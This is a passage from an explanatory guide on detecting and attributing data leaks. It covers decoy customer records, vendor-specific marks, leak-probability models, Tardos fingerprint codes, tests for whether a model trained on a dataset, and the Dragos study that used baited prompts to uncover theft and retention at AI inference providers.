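| 10% (1,000 records) | 88% | 9.5% | 29 | 598 |
| 0.5% (50 records) | 9.5% | 0.5% | 598 | About 12,000 |

Twenty decoys are plenty if the vendor copies the whole customer table and the buyer writes to everyone on it. They are much less useful if the copy is small or few people use it. In the worst case in the table, the client would need more decoys than it has real customers. For a 95% chance of detection, the client needs about 3 ÷ *fq* decoys, or 600 when *fq* is 0.005.

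The value of *q* is the weakest part of the calculation because the client usually has to guess it. It is sensible to try several values and plan for one of the lower ones.

#### Selective copying

The formula assumes that the vendor copies records at random, but people who keep or sell data usually want particular records. In the running example, the 400 accounts due for renewal are the most valuable to a competitor. They make up 4% of the table, so with 20 decoys and *q* = 1 the formula gives a 56% chance of detecting a vendor that copies only those accounts. If the client gave all its decoys later renewal dates to keep them out of the report, the real chance is zero.

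If 5 of the 20 decoys are due for renewal, a vendor that copies everyone on the renewal list will copy all 5. The client is then certain to detect the copy if *q* is 1, and has a 23% chance if *q* is 0.05. The client should therefore plant separate decoys in each group of records that someone might want, as if each group were its own table. Such groups include the largest contracts or the customers in one region.

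This can conflict with keeping the report accurate. For a 95% chance of detection with *q* = 0.05, the client would need 59 false customers among those due for renewal. They would make up 13% of the accounts in the report, and the client would have to remove them all without making a mistake. Many clients would reasonably settle for a lower chance.

#### Triggers that depend on each other

The formula also assumes that copied decoys raise alarms independently. In practice, a single decision may affect all of them. Suppose the buyer of a stolen list has a 5% chance of ever sending a mailing, and any mailing goes to everyone on the list. Each decoy still has a *q* of 0.05, but either all the copied decoys raise an alarm or none do. If the vendor copied the whole table, the chance of detection is 5%, not the 64% shown above, and adding more decoys wouldn't raise it.

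The client can detect a copy of 1,000 records only if the buyer sends a mailing and the copy includes at least one of the 20 decoys. The chance of both is 0.05 × 0.88, or about 4.4%, which is roughly half the 9.5% that the formula gives.

Faults on the client's side can have the same effect. If all 20 email addresses are on one domain and its mail server fails, none of them can raise an alarm. Using several domains and mail services reduces this risk. Mixing kinds of token also helps, because someone who never sends email may still call a phone number. But a client planning for the worst should count decoys that depend on the same event as one decoy.

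## Tracing a leaked copy to the vendor that received it

When someone writes to a fictitious customer, the client learns that a copy of its table exists outside. If it gave the table to three vendors, it needs to find out which vendor's copy the sender used. It can do this with recipient marks, which are differences in wording, data or formatting that make each vendor's copy unique. The client lists the marks in its token register and checks any data that surfaces against the list.

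### Marking each vendor's copy

Decoy records are the easiest marks to add to a table. For example, an invented customer named Tom Hallett might appear only in vendor A's copy, while vendor B's has a different one.

Differences in wording suit longer documents. Suppose a sales review has ten sentences that the client can each write in two ways, such as "will probably leave" and "is likely to leave". That makes 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible copies. A leak may quote only part of the review, so the client should spread the differences out. With three vendors, it can make any two copies differ in at least six of the ten sentences, so that any five of the ten are enough to identify the copy.

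Hidden formatting, such as the character changes in the steganographic canary files described earlier, doesn't change the visible text, so it is useful for a contract, where the client can't change a word.

These marks differ in how well they survive ordinary handling:

| Recipient mark | After conversion to another format | After summarizing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden formatting | Sometimes survives | Lost |
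| Different wording | Survives | Mostly lost |
| Decoy record or other invented fact | Survives | Survives if the summary uses the fact |

Converting a file keeps its words and figures but may rebuild everything else, which can erase an invisible mark. Summarizing it replaces the words too but keeps the facts. An invented fact can therefore survive both, because it is part of the content people want to keep.

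Even a total can show which vendor's copy leaked. In the running example, the 400 real accounts due for renewal are worth $480,000 in total. Adding five fake accounts worth $1,000 each to vendor A's copy raises its total to $485,000, while adding five worth $1,300 each to vendor B's copy raises its total to $486,500. A competitor who mentions $485,000 has probably seen something based on A's copy. If the competitor rounds the figure to "about half a million", it no longer identifies the vendor.

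The client should add invented records to each vendor's copy and leave the real records unchanged. Shifting a real customer's renewal date by a different number of days in each copy would also identify the vendor well, but an agent might then give that customer the wrong date.

#### A seeded voter list in Alberta

Invented records can survive a change of format, as they did in a 2026 case in Canada. Elections Alberta, the province's election agency, gives political parties copies of the voter list, each with different fake names. In April, a separatist group called the Centurion Project had an online database where anyone with the link could look up the names and home addresses of nearly three million voters. According to Global News, investigators matched fake names in the database to the copy that the Republican Party of Alberta, a pro-independence party, had legally received in 2025.

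By then the list had become a searchable website. The fake names still worked because a database of voters is no use without names.

An anonymous tip, not the names, alerted the investigators. *Alberta's elections agency calls for stricter voter list changes, more authority* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the agency had known of possible misuse for a few weeks before it opened an investigation. The agency had said that it originally lacked enough evidence to act.

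### Estimating which vendor leaked

Even without marks, the client can compare the leaked records with what each vendor received. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina (2011) developed a model for this. They call the recipients of the data "agents", but they mean any third party with a copy, not AI systems. The model uses four quantities:

- *S* is the set of leaked records.
- *R<sub>i</sub>* is the set of records that recipient *i* received.
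- |*V<sub>t</sub>*| is the number of recipients who had record *t*.
- *p* is the chance that whoever holds the leaked data got a given record elsewhere, for example from a public website.

For a single leaked record, the chance that it came from one of the recipients is 1 − *p*. The model divides this equally among those who had the record, so each of them leaked it with probability (1 − *p*) ÷ |*V<sub>t</sub>*|. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that a particular recipient did not leak the record. Multiplying these chances for every leaked record the recipient held gives the chance that it leaked none of them, and the rest is its probability of guilt:

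*P(i leaked) = 1 − ∏ (1 − (1 − p) ÷ |V<sub>t</sub>|)*, where the product covers every record in both *S* and *R<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose five customer records surface. Three of them went to both vendor A and vendor B, and the other two went only to A. If *p* is 0.5, A leaked each shared record with probability 0.25 and each of the other two with probability 0.5:

- Vendor A: 1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup> × 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 0.89
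- Vendor B: 1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup> = 0.58

Suppose Tom Hallett's record, which only A received, is also in the leak. Hallett is a fictitious customer, so nobody could have found his record elsewhere, and *p* for it is close to 0. If *p* is 0.001, the chance that A leaked nothing falls by a factor of 1,000, and A's probability of guilt rises to 0.9999.

The fictitious record matters most when the real data is easy to find:

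| *p* for the real records | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor A, with Hallett's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.83 | More than 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.9999 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.9993 |

To estimate *p*, Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina suggest asking someone with resources similar to the suspected holder's to find the same kind of data independently. If that person finds the email addresses of 90 out of 100 customers, *p* is about 0.9.

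#### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes that each record reached its new holder independently of the others, that it came from either one recipient or a source outside the group of recipients, and that every recipient who had it is equally likely to have leaked it. Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, since people usually leak whole files.

In the example, the probabilities for A and B add up to more than 1 because both vendors may have leaked. The model's probability that both did is about 50%, which is far too high if leaks are rare, since one leak from A would explain all five records. B's probability also stays at 0.58 after Hallett's record is found, although most people would suspect B less once they had strong evidence against A.

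A rough alternative is to assume that exactly one vendor leaked the data and that A and B were equally likely to have done so beforehand. If it was A, its copy accounts for all five records. If it was B, the two records that B never had must both have come from elsewhere, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 that A leaked the data, which gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and this calculation is no more certain than the original.

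The error grows with the size of the leak. If both vendors received the whole table and 20 real records surface, the formula gives each vendor a probability of 1 − 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 99.7%, which doesn't help the client tell which vendor leaked them.

The client can make a leak easier to trace by giving vendors different data. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina propose ways of dividing records among recipients for this purpose without altering the data. They say that adding realistic fake records can also help in some cases. A client with two vendors could give each a different half of the accounts due for renewal. If both vendors need every account, the client has to rely on recipient marks.

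### Whose copy leaked, and who leaked it

A probability of 0.9999 for vendor A means that the data almost certainly came from A's copy, but not that A sold it. As with an alarm from a planted cloud key, a subcontractor or an intruder could be responsible for the leak.

The leak may also have come from the client, since the marked copy was on its systems before A received it and an intruder could have taken it from there. *p* for Hallett's record is therefore close to 0 only if the client can rule out a leak on its own side. The client should store each marked copy separately, limit who can open it and check the access log for unexpected reads.

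In Alberta, the elections agency could identify the party whose copy was in the database but not the person who passed it on. The agency's lawyer, Joey Redman, told the court, "I don't know if the list was left out on a desk". The Centurion Project said it had relied on a third party for its data. The party's leader said the party had told the group not to use any information that might have come from it. In December, Farrell reported that several investigations were still under way, including one by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

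Finding the copy gave the investigators a starting point. Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) describes a court order that gave the party and the group four days to name everyone who had received the list or had access to it. The agency also began checking incoming petitions for the fake names from the party's copy, since a match could mean that someone had used the list to fill in the petition.

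A client can write a similar duty into its contract, requiring a vendor whose marked copy surfaces to list everyone who had access to it. It can also ask the vendor to put a separate mark in the copy it gives each subcontractor. If a copy with a subcontractor's mark surfaces, the client has far fewer possible sources to investigate, although an intruder could still have taken the data from the subcontractor. Both measures work only if the vendor cooperates and keeps good records.

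Marks can also point to the wrong person when a recipient passes on a copy for innocent reasons. In 2008, Elon Musk reportedly sent Tesla's employees slightly different versions of an email to find out who was leaking. The company's top lawyer, unaware of the plan, forwarded the version he had received to staff. Any of them could then have leaked that version, and its marks would have pointed to the lawyer.

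The client doesn't always need to know who was responsible. Alberta's government has introduced a bill that would make recipients of the voter list liable if there is a breach. With a similar term in its contract, a client would only have to prove that the data came from the vendor's copy.

### Vendors that combine their copies

The discussion so far assumes that each leak comes from a single copy. In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, Boneh and Shaw consider recipients who work together. These recipients can compare their copies to find where the marks differ, then alter those marks to hide their identities.

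To defend against this, the client can give some decoy records to more than one vendor, because two vendors can't find a decoy they share by comparing their copies. With three vendors, A, B and C, the client could create six groups of decoys, one for each vendor alone and one for each pair. If the only decoys in the leaked data are from the group that A and B share, the data probably came from one or both of them, and C's copy could not have supplied those records.

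This soon becomes impractical because *n* vendors need 2<sup>n</sup> − 2 groups, which is 1,022 for ten vendors. Collusion-resistant codes achieve something similar with random marks.

#### How a Tardos code works

*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) introduced a code for data with many places where a copy may or may not have a mark. For each place, the client secretly chooses a probability *q* and gives each recipient's copy the mark with that probability, so some marks are common and others rare.

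When a copy surfaces, the client calculates a suspicion score for every recipient. It looks only at places where the leaked copy has a mark:

- A recipient who has the same mark gains √((1 − *q*) ÷ *q*) points.
- A recipient who lacks it loses √(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) points.

If one recipient in ten gets a mark, having it adds 3 points to a recipient's score and lacking it subtracts about 0.33. A rare mark counts for more because an innocent recipient is less likely to have it by chance. An innocent recipient's score averages zero (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 0.33 ≈ 0), while colluders' scores tend to rise because the leaked copy was made from their copies. The client accuses anyone whose score is above a set threshold.

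*Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* (Škorić, Vladimirova et al.) sets out two guarantees. The chance of accusing any particular innocent recipient stays below a limit the client chooses, however many others collude. If there are no more colluders than the code allows for, the chance of accusing none of them also stays below a small limit, which the client chooses separately. The client may not identify all of them.

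The limit on the chance of accusing an innocent recipient needs to be very low, because a few wrong accusations would cast doubt on all the others. It applies to each innocent recipient separately, so with 50 recipients and a limit of 0.001, the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient could be almost 5%. The client can tolerate a higher risk of missing the colluders, since it may catch them after another leak.

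#### How many marks it takes

The number of marks in Tardos's original code is:

*m = 100 × c² × ln(1 ÷ ε)*, with the logarithm rounded up,

where *c* is the largest number of colluders the code allows for and *ε* is the limit on accusing a particular innocent recipient. For 10 colluders and a limit of 0.001, that is 100 × 100 × 7 = 70,000 places. Tardos proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor, and Boneh and Shaw's earlier codes needed roughly the square of this length. Škorić and colleagues found that a code about five times shorter would usually do, which still leaves about 14,000 places.

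The paper deals mainly with music and films, and reports that a typical system can reliably read about seven hidden bits per minute of video. At that rate, 14,000 marks would take more than 30 hours of film. A customer table with 20 decoys has far too few places for that many marks, so a client with a few vendors is better off using shared groups of decoys.

The guarantees also assume that colluders leave a mark unchanged wherever their copies agree. A summary doesn't meet that condition, because it can lose marks that every copy has.

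### Copies absorbed into a model's training

A vendor could train a model on the customer table and then delete the files. The client would have no leaked list to search for marks, but the model might have learned some of them. The client can prepare for this by planting text that a model would be very unlikely to produce unless it had trained on that text.

#### Measuring what a model has memorized

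Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted random sequences in training data and measured how strongly models favored them over similar sequences not in the data. They wanted to let developers test their own models for memorized secrets.

Suppose the client adds the sentence "Hallett's account reference is 483920" to vendor A's copy, having picked the six digits at random. There were a million numbers it could have picked. To test a model, it works out how probable the model makes the sentence with each of the million numbers and sorts them, with the most probable first. The position of the real number is its rank, and the measure is:

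*exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(number of possible sequences) − log<sub>2</sub>(rank)*

If the real number ranks first, its exposure is log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000), or about 20, the highest possible value. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10. A model that was not trained on the number would have a 0.1% chance (1,000 in 1,000,000) of ranking it in the top 1,000. In general, the chance that a number the model was not trained on has an exposure of at least *k* is about 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>, which makes the measure easy to use as evidence.

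Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on 5 MB of financial news to which they had added one sentence containing a social security number. The model completed the number when given its first few digits. In another experiment, they planted "The random number is 281265017", and the model ranked it first out of a billion possibilities, with about 15 times the probability of the next one.

The researchers planted sequences between 1 and 10,000 times in the training data for Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. They trained the model on a billion sequences. The rarest planted sequences had negligible exposure, and even one planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences fully memorized a sequence after four insertions.

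These models were much smaller than today's, but the comparison suggests that the client's chances depend on how much other data is in the training set. Twenty fictitious customers might leave a clear trace in a model that a vendor fine-tunes (trains further for a particular purpose) on a few clients' files, but they could easily disappear in a general model trained on a large part of the internet.

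Calculating exposure requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Perturb Your Data* (December 2025) describes SPECTRA, a method with the same requirement. The owner publishes a paraphrased version of a text and later compares the suspect model's scores for it with another model's. SPECTRA detected every dataset used for training, with no false positives.

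Researchers still use exposure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants secret codes in fine-tuning examples and compares the probability of the planted code with that of alternatives, because this can reveal slight memorization even when the model never produces the code in its answers. A client that can only read the answers would miss those cases.

#### Testing with ordinary access

Several recent methods can detect whether a model was trained on a dataset using only the text the model writes. They put a faint statistical pattern into the whole dataset and look for it in the model's output. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), the owner rewrites the data using a secret key that slightly favors some word choices. A model trained on the rewritten data learns this preference, which shows mostly in places where several words would fit. The test scores the model's words in those places. The average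 score is 0.5 for a model not trained on the data, so a clearly higher average is evidence of training.

*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) watermarks a dataset with pairs of words. A program picks 250 pairs of fairly common words at random, and a language model edits the dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. The edits are meant to preserve the meaning. To test a suspect model, the researchers collect 20,000 of its answers to a simple prompt and check whether the chosen pairs appear together unusually often compared with all other possible pairs.

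If 2% of all possible pairs appear together more often than a set threshold, about 5 of the 250 chosen pairs should do so by chance. The probability that 15 or more do so by chance is roughly 1 in 5,000. This holds however the model works, because the pairs were chosen at random and the output of a model not trained on the copy has no connection with that choice. The owner can therefore set the risk of a false accusation in advance.

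Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 1,000 marked examples from each of three sets of test questions. With false positives limited to 5%, their method detected the training in 58 of 60 runs, while the method from *Leave No TRACE* detected it in 36. Huang's method still worked when the marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data.

The conditions favored detection because the models were small, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, and went through the data three times during fine-tuning. A large general model would probably retain much less of the pattern. The method also needs a lot of prose to edit, so a client could use it on salespeople's notes or reports but not on a column of renewal dates. To find out which vendor's copy a model learned from, the client would need different word pairs for each vendor and should set a stricter threshold for detection because it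 would be running several tests.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) considers text that someone rewords completely before training. Its tests could still separate trained from untrained cases with an AUC above 0.86. AUC is the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen trained case higher than a randomly chosen untrained one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal survived because some of the planted text steers the model toward particular topics, and rewording doesn't change the topic, which fits the earlier point about invented facts. But at an AUC of 0.86, the test would put about one pair in seven in the wrong order, so it would be weak evidence on its own. The paper also takes its estimates of how well each kind of canary works from earlier research.

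#### Asking about the fictitious customers

A client that has already planted false customers can run a simpler test by asking the model about them. Suppose it planted 20, with renewal dates chosen at random across the year, and asks the model for each one's date. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The chance of guessing at least two of the 20 correctly is about 0.14%, so two correct answers would be good evidence that the model had learned from the table. The client should also ask about invented customers that it never planted, to see how the model responds to names that can't have been in its training data.

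The test has to run on an account with no access to the client's files or to earlier conversations about them. Otherwise, the model may be reading Hallett's renewal date from a stored document, which could indicate retention but wouldn't prove training.

Each question also gives the fictitious name to the company that runs the model, which may log it or use it in later training. The client should therefore set aside a few fictitious customers for these tests and record the date of each test in the register. The client should never include the correct answer in a question.

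## What baited accounts and prompts have revealed about remote services

A client can test a vendor by planting 20 false customers in the data it hands over. Two research teams have run similar tests on a much larger scale, also without being able to inspect the internal workings of the services. One tested whether websites had lost their users' passwords. The other, in 2026, tested what happens to prompts after they reach an AI service, which is much closer to the client's problem.

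### Tripwire: baited accounts at 2,300 websites

*Tripwire* (DeBlasio, Savage and colleagues, 2017) describes software that registered accounts at about 2,300 websites. Each account had its own email address, and the mailbox used the same password as the website account. Only the website had received that address and password, so a stranger who logged in to the mailbox had probably got them from the site. Like an in-scope canary, the password was something the site needed for its normal work, and only its use elsewhere signaled a possible leak.

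Strangers logged in to mailboxes linked to 19 of the sites, or about 0.8%. One of these sites belonged to an American startup with more than 45 million active customers. UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Develop Simple Tool to Detect Website Data Breach* also reports that popular sites were as likely to be hacked as unpopular ones.

The passwords could also have leaked from the email provider or from the researchers' own computers. The team therefore created more than 100,000 other mailboxes with the same provider that it never used to register anywhere. Nobody logged in to any of them, so the true rate of such leaks was probably below 0.003% (3 ÷ 100,000), far too low to explain the 19 sites. A client can copy this control by inventing a few customers and keeping them out of every vendor's data. If one of these invented customers gets mail, the leak is probably on the client's side.

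The researchers also registered at least two accounts per site, one with an easy password and one with ten random characters. If a site stores only hashes of its passwords, a thief who steals the hashes can guess the easy password but not the random one. If strangers opened the mailboxes linked to both accounts, the site had probably stored its passwords in readable form.

The team told the affected sites what it had found. The larger ones took the warning seriously, but none of the sites told their customers.

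### How the Dragos study worked

HD Moore, the chief research officer of the security company Dragos, published the second study on November 19, 2026. From July to November, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Many were inference providers, which run AI models on their own machines for other businesses. A vendor may rent its agent's model from one, so Moore was testing a part of the chain that a client normally can't see.

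According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use the bait. The team used several kinds:

| Bait in the prompt | What set it off |
|---|---|
| AWS key for an empty account | Someone tried the key |
| Password for a remote server | Someone tried to log in |
| Unique web address or host name | A person or program tried to reach it |
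| Reference to a private code repository | Someone tried to copy the code |

The team put each secret in a single prompt to one provider and never reused it. Suppose the team sends a key to provider A at 3:00 p.m. on October 24, in a request marked for zero data retention (ZDR). If someone tries that key a week later, the team can look up the provider, model, time and privacy setting of the request that contained it.

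Single-use secrets can also show when a theft happened. If someone tries every key sent between 3:00 and 3:20 but none sent earlier or later that day, the thief was probably copying traffic during those 20 minutes.

### Intruders at three providers

According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), researchers found attackers stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until the researchers told them. The earliest breach had begun in mid-July.

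In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attacker tried some of them within hours, searched the empty accounts for stored files and passwords, and tried to create new users that would still work if the owner canceled the key. Altogether, the stolen keys led to tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

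Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected on arrival, before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it entered the service. A client whose bait is in a shared folder would not have this clue, because the vendor decides what to send to the model and when.

The same attacker seems to have broken into two of the providers, since one rented server tried secrets from both. On November 1, the attacker began checking whether the stolen keys still worked, using ARTEX, the AI attack software that Tracebit later tested against its own canaries.

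The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). This inference is reasonable because an intruder who copies everything as it arrives has no reason to take only the researchers' prompts.

### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

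Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one online marketplace, anyone with access to a model can sell its use, and the seller with the lowest price gets the request. Some sellers offered very low prices, logged the requests they received, and read them. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections.

One person, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to the researchers' servers. The same computer then tried several of the planted AWS keys. These attempts are stronger evidence than an opened link, because the person had clearly read the prompts and tried to use their contents.

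One of the keys was not meant for the marketplace. Dragos had sent it through a router, a service that passes customers' requests to other companies' models, and the router had forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace without its customers' knowledge. The router's operator has since told Dragos that this has stopped. When the team traced about 2,000 routes, it found several hundred systems it couldn't identify. It also found a seller that added several hundred words of hidden text to every prompt.

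### A lab that opened the planted links

Dragos's published research also describes an unnamed Chinese AI lab. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models. They opened the addresses in about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), so the privacy settings offered no visible protection.

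The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified the company as MiniMax. MiniMax replied on November 24 to an earlier warning about its models. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary on anoni.net, MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, including requests marked ZDR (zero data retention), logged them and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax turned the system off for the affected routes it had confirmed and deleted the addresses from the log. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that anyone outside the company had received prompts or answers, apart from the visits to the addresses.

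Security software often visits links to check whether they are dangerous, so MiniMax's explanation is plausible for many of the alarms. It explains less well why a program on another company's cloud later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only when the prompts had gone to MiniMax's models. Trying to copy a repository goes further than recording and visiting a web address.

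송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, a Korean news report, that someone opened links in test prompts 40 to 130 hours after the prompts were sent to MiniMax models. The links must therefore have been stored somewhere for at least 40 hours.

The clearest case of a person seeing a stored prompt came 24 days after Dragos sent it. Someone posted the prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link when it reported the problem, so whoever posted the full link was working from a stored copy of the prompt. The Hacker News doesn't name the provider that received the prompt.

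Large American companies also set off alarms. One was still visiting a secret link more than two months after receiving it in a single request to its search service. A search company has an obvious reason to collect web addresses, but a customer who put a private link in a query probably wouldn't expect the company to keep visiting it.

### Which company on the route was responsible

A single-use secret identifies a request, but several companies may have handled that request. Suppose a vendor's agent sends part of the customer table to a router. The router passes it to a hosting company, which forwards it to the model's developer. The router, host and developer can all read the full text. If someone then tries to use a planted key from the table, the client knows which task it came from but can't tell which of the four companies the thief took it from.

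Researchers who choose their own routes can narrow this down by changing one company at a time. The figures in this example are invented:

| Route | Prompts sent | Secret links opened |
|---|---|---|
| Host A, model from lab X | 100 | 60 |
| Host B, model from lab X | 100 | 55 |
| Host A, model from lab Y | 100 | 0 |

The results point to lab X because links leaked through both hosts, but only with that lab's model. Dragos found a similar pattern. Baited prompts sent to American hosting companies that resell the Chinese lab's models triggered the same link-opening system as prompts sent directly to the lab, so the prompts, or at least their links, were reaching the lab.

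The comparison works only if the researchers know the real routes, and the router that secretly used the marketplace shows that they may not. Novita, a hosting company, has since disclosed a similar problem, in which a routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, which its customers didn't expect. A customer that had chosen Novita to keep its prompts away from MiniMax would have wrongly left MiniMax off its list of suspects.

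Even with the right list, the three breached providers could easily have looked guilty to anyone who saw only the alarms.

A client usually can't change the route its prompts take, because the vendor chooses it. But the client can ask the vendor to name every company that handles its prompts and to give notice before changing any of them. The vendor might also agree to send a few baited test prompts by each route, without any of the client's real data. This would give the client some evidence about those companies, though it wouldn't test the vendor itself.

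### What happened to zero data retention

Some of the stolen requests in two of the three breaches carried the ZDR setting. As Moore put it, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." An intruder can copy requests as they arrive even if the provider stores nothing, so the thefts don't by themselves prove that those providers broke their promise not to store requests.

MiniMax's reply is better evidence of a broken promise, because the company confirmed that it had stored web addresses from ZDR requests. It said it stored only part of each request, for security purposes. But anyone who has a private link may be able to open the document behind it, so the link can be as sensitive as a password. A customer who had been promised that nothing would be kept would have good reason to object.

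ZDR can also fail by accident. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Dragos*, a German news report, that the researchers concluded a privacy setting binds only the first company to receive a request. If that company forwards the prompt without passing on the restriction, the next one may store it under its ordinary terms. A vendor can therefore honestly tell its client that it uses ZDR while another company keeps the data.

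Dragos recommends specifying by name which companies a router can send requests to, checking that the privacy settings change where requests go, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. It says some of the cheap capacity on those marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A client can ask its vendor about each of these points, and should also ask for an explanation if an agent that uses an expensive model has an unusually low price.

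### Why the study gives no rate of copying

The number of alarms alone doesn't show what share of the prompts was copied because, as with decoy customers, a copied secret raises an alarm only if someone uses it. The couple of hundred keys from the largest breach amount to about one alarm per 10,000 of the two million prompts. That rate would mean that thieves copied 0.01% of the prompts if they tried every secret they found, but 10% if they tried only one in a thousand.

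The prompts also weren't a random sample of what customers send. The researchers chose which services to test, how often and when, and the largest theft happened in a few short periods. A test that missed those periods could have found nothing at the same provider. The figure for the Chinese lab is more informative because the lab opened more than half of the links, but it measures how often the lab opened links, not how often it kept whole prompts.

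Tripwire has the same limitation. Its count of 19 breached websites is a minimum, because thieves may have stolen passwords from other sites without trying them on the matching email accounts.

For the same reason, Dragos's results don't clear the services where no bait went off.

### The responses of OpenRouter and the providers

OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to many inference providers, responded on November 22. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announces that the company had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. OpenRouter also withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection to one model. Some of these belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, but the others lost eligibility as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations.

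The company said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and is checking network routes for prompts that providers forward to others. Endpoints that lost their ZDR status must pass a review to regain it.

By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Dragos hasn't named the three it found breached, and Cornelißen notes that neither company has confirmed whether they are the same three. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) lists three removed companies, but its source is a post on X.

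Several providers have published their own accounts:

- **Together AI** said on November 21 that one of its AI coding agents had accidentally published a credential in a public code repository. An outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July. The company said it had collected the samples with authorization, for testing.
- **Phala** said that an attacker had taken over a server and could read requests while a model processed them. The affected requests came through OpenRouter between October 21 and November 8.
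- **Atlas Cloud**, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers who had used three of them to treat any confidential information they had sent as exposed.

Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that the prompt samples stolen from Together AI included five of the researchers' decoy credentials. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider tested secrets found in the samples. Providers have rarely explained how bait got from their systems to a thief. In this case, the leak resulted from a collection of old prompts and a coding agent's mistake, not from a dishonest employee or an attack on the machines running the models. Together AI has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

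Phala's case is more surprising because the company sells protection against this kind of access. Its customers' prompts are supposed to be readable only inside protected hardware, which issues a signed certificate showing what code it is running. Cornelißen reports that the server the attacker took over was handling real requests without the full set of protections. Miller explains that customers can check such certificates before sending a prompt. But a client whose vendor sends the prompts would depend on the vendor to check them.

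## Judging an alarm, and judging silence

MiniMax attributed many of the alarms in the Dragos study to its own security software, and Dragos had nearly two million prompts to check that explanation against. A client may have only one alarm from one token, and has to work out whether someone misused its data or a mail scanner opened a link. If no alarm comes, the client has to decide how strongly that suggests its data wasn't misused.

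### What to do when an alarm arrives

1. Save the alert, the access log and the token register before anyone changes them.
2. Look up the token in the register to find its vendor, task and date.
3. List everyone who held the token, including the client's own staff, the vendor's subcontractors and the company that supplied the token.
4. Compare the time of the trigger with the start and end of the task.
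5. Look for innocent causes.
6. Revoke any access the vendor still has, and question the vendor.

Writing a renewal report doesn't require a cloud key, so if someone tries a planted one while the vendor still has access, the client should save the alert and disable the vendor's credential within minutes. But an alert from a canary document during the task rarely justifies stopping the work.

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, a 2006 manual from the US standards agency, advises keeping evidence by default when it is unclear whether anyone will need it. To decide what to collect first, investigators weigh each source's likely value, how soon it will disappear and how hard it is to collect. The client's access log may last for months, but a mail server may soon overwrite its delivery log, so the client should copy the delivery log first.

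The client should compute a message digest, a short code that changes if the file changes, for each file it saves. Staff should examine only copies, and can confirm that a copy matches the original by comparing their digests. NIST also recommends a chain of custody, which is a log of everyone who has held the evidence, what they did with it and when.

A token is still useful after it goes off. Grafana Labs archives it, because an attacker may reuse or sell it, and plants a new one in its place. If the token is an email address, the client should keep receiving mail there, since a message from a second sender might mean the list is spreading. Grafana Labs also advises acknowledging each alert promptly, because Thinkst's system may otherwise group later alerts with the first, and the client could miss triggers from other network addresses.

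Comparing times is easy to get wrong because records may use different time zones. Thinkst's *Notification Timezones* explains that notifications use UTC by default, while the company's web console uses the time zone of the reader's browser. If a client in New York receives an alert stamped 19:40 on December 7, the trigger happened at 2:40 p.m. local time. An employee who took the stamp for local time would place the trigger five hours too late, perhaps after the agent had finished.

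### Innocent causes

Many programs open links and files to protect or help their users, and this can set off a token just as a thief would.

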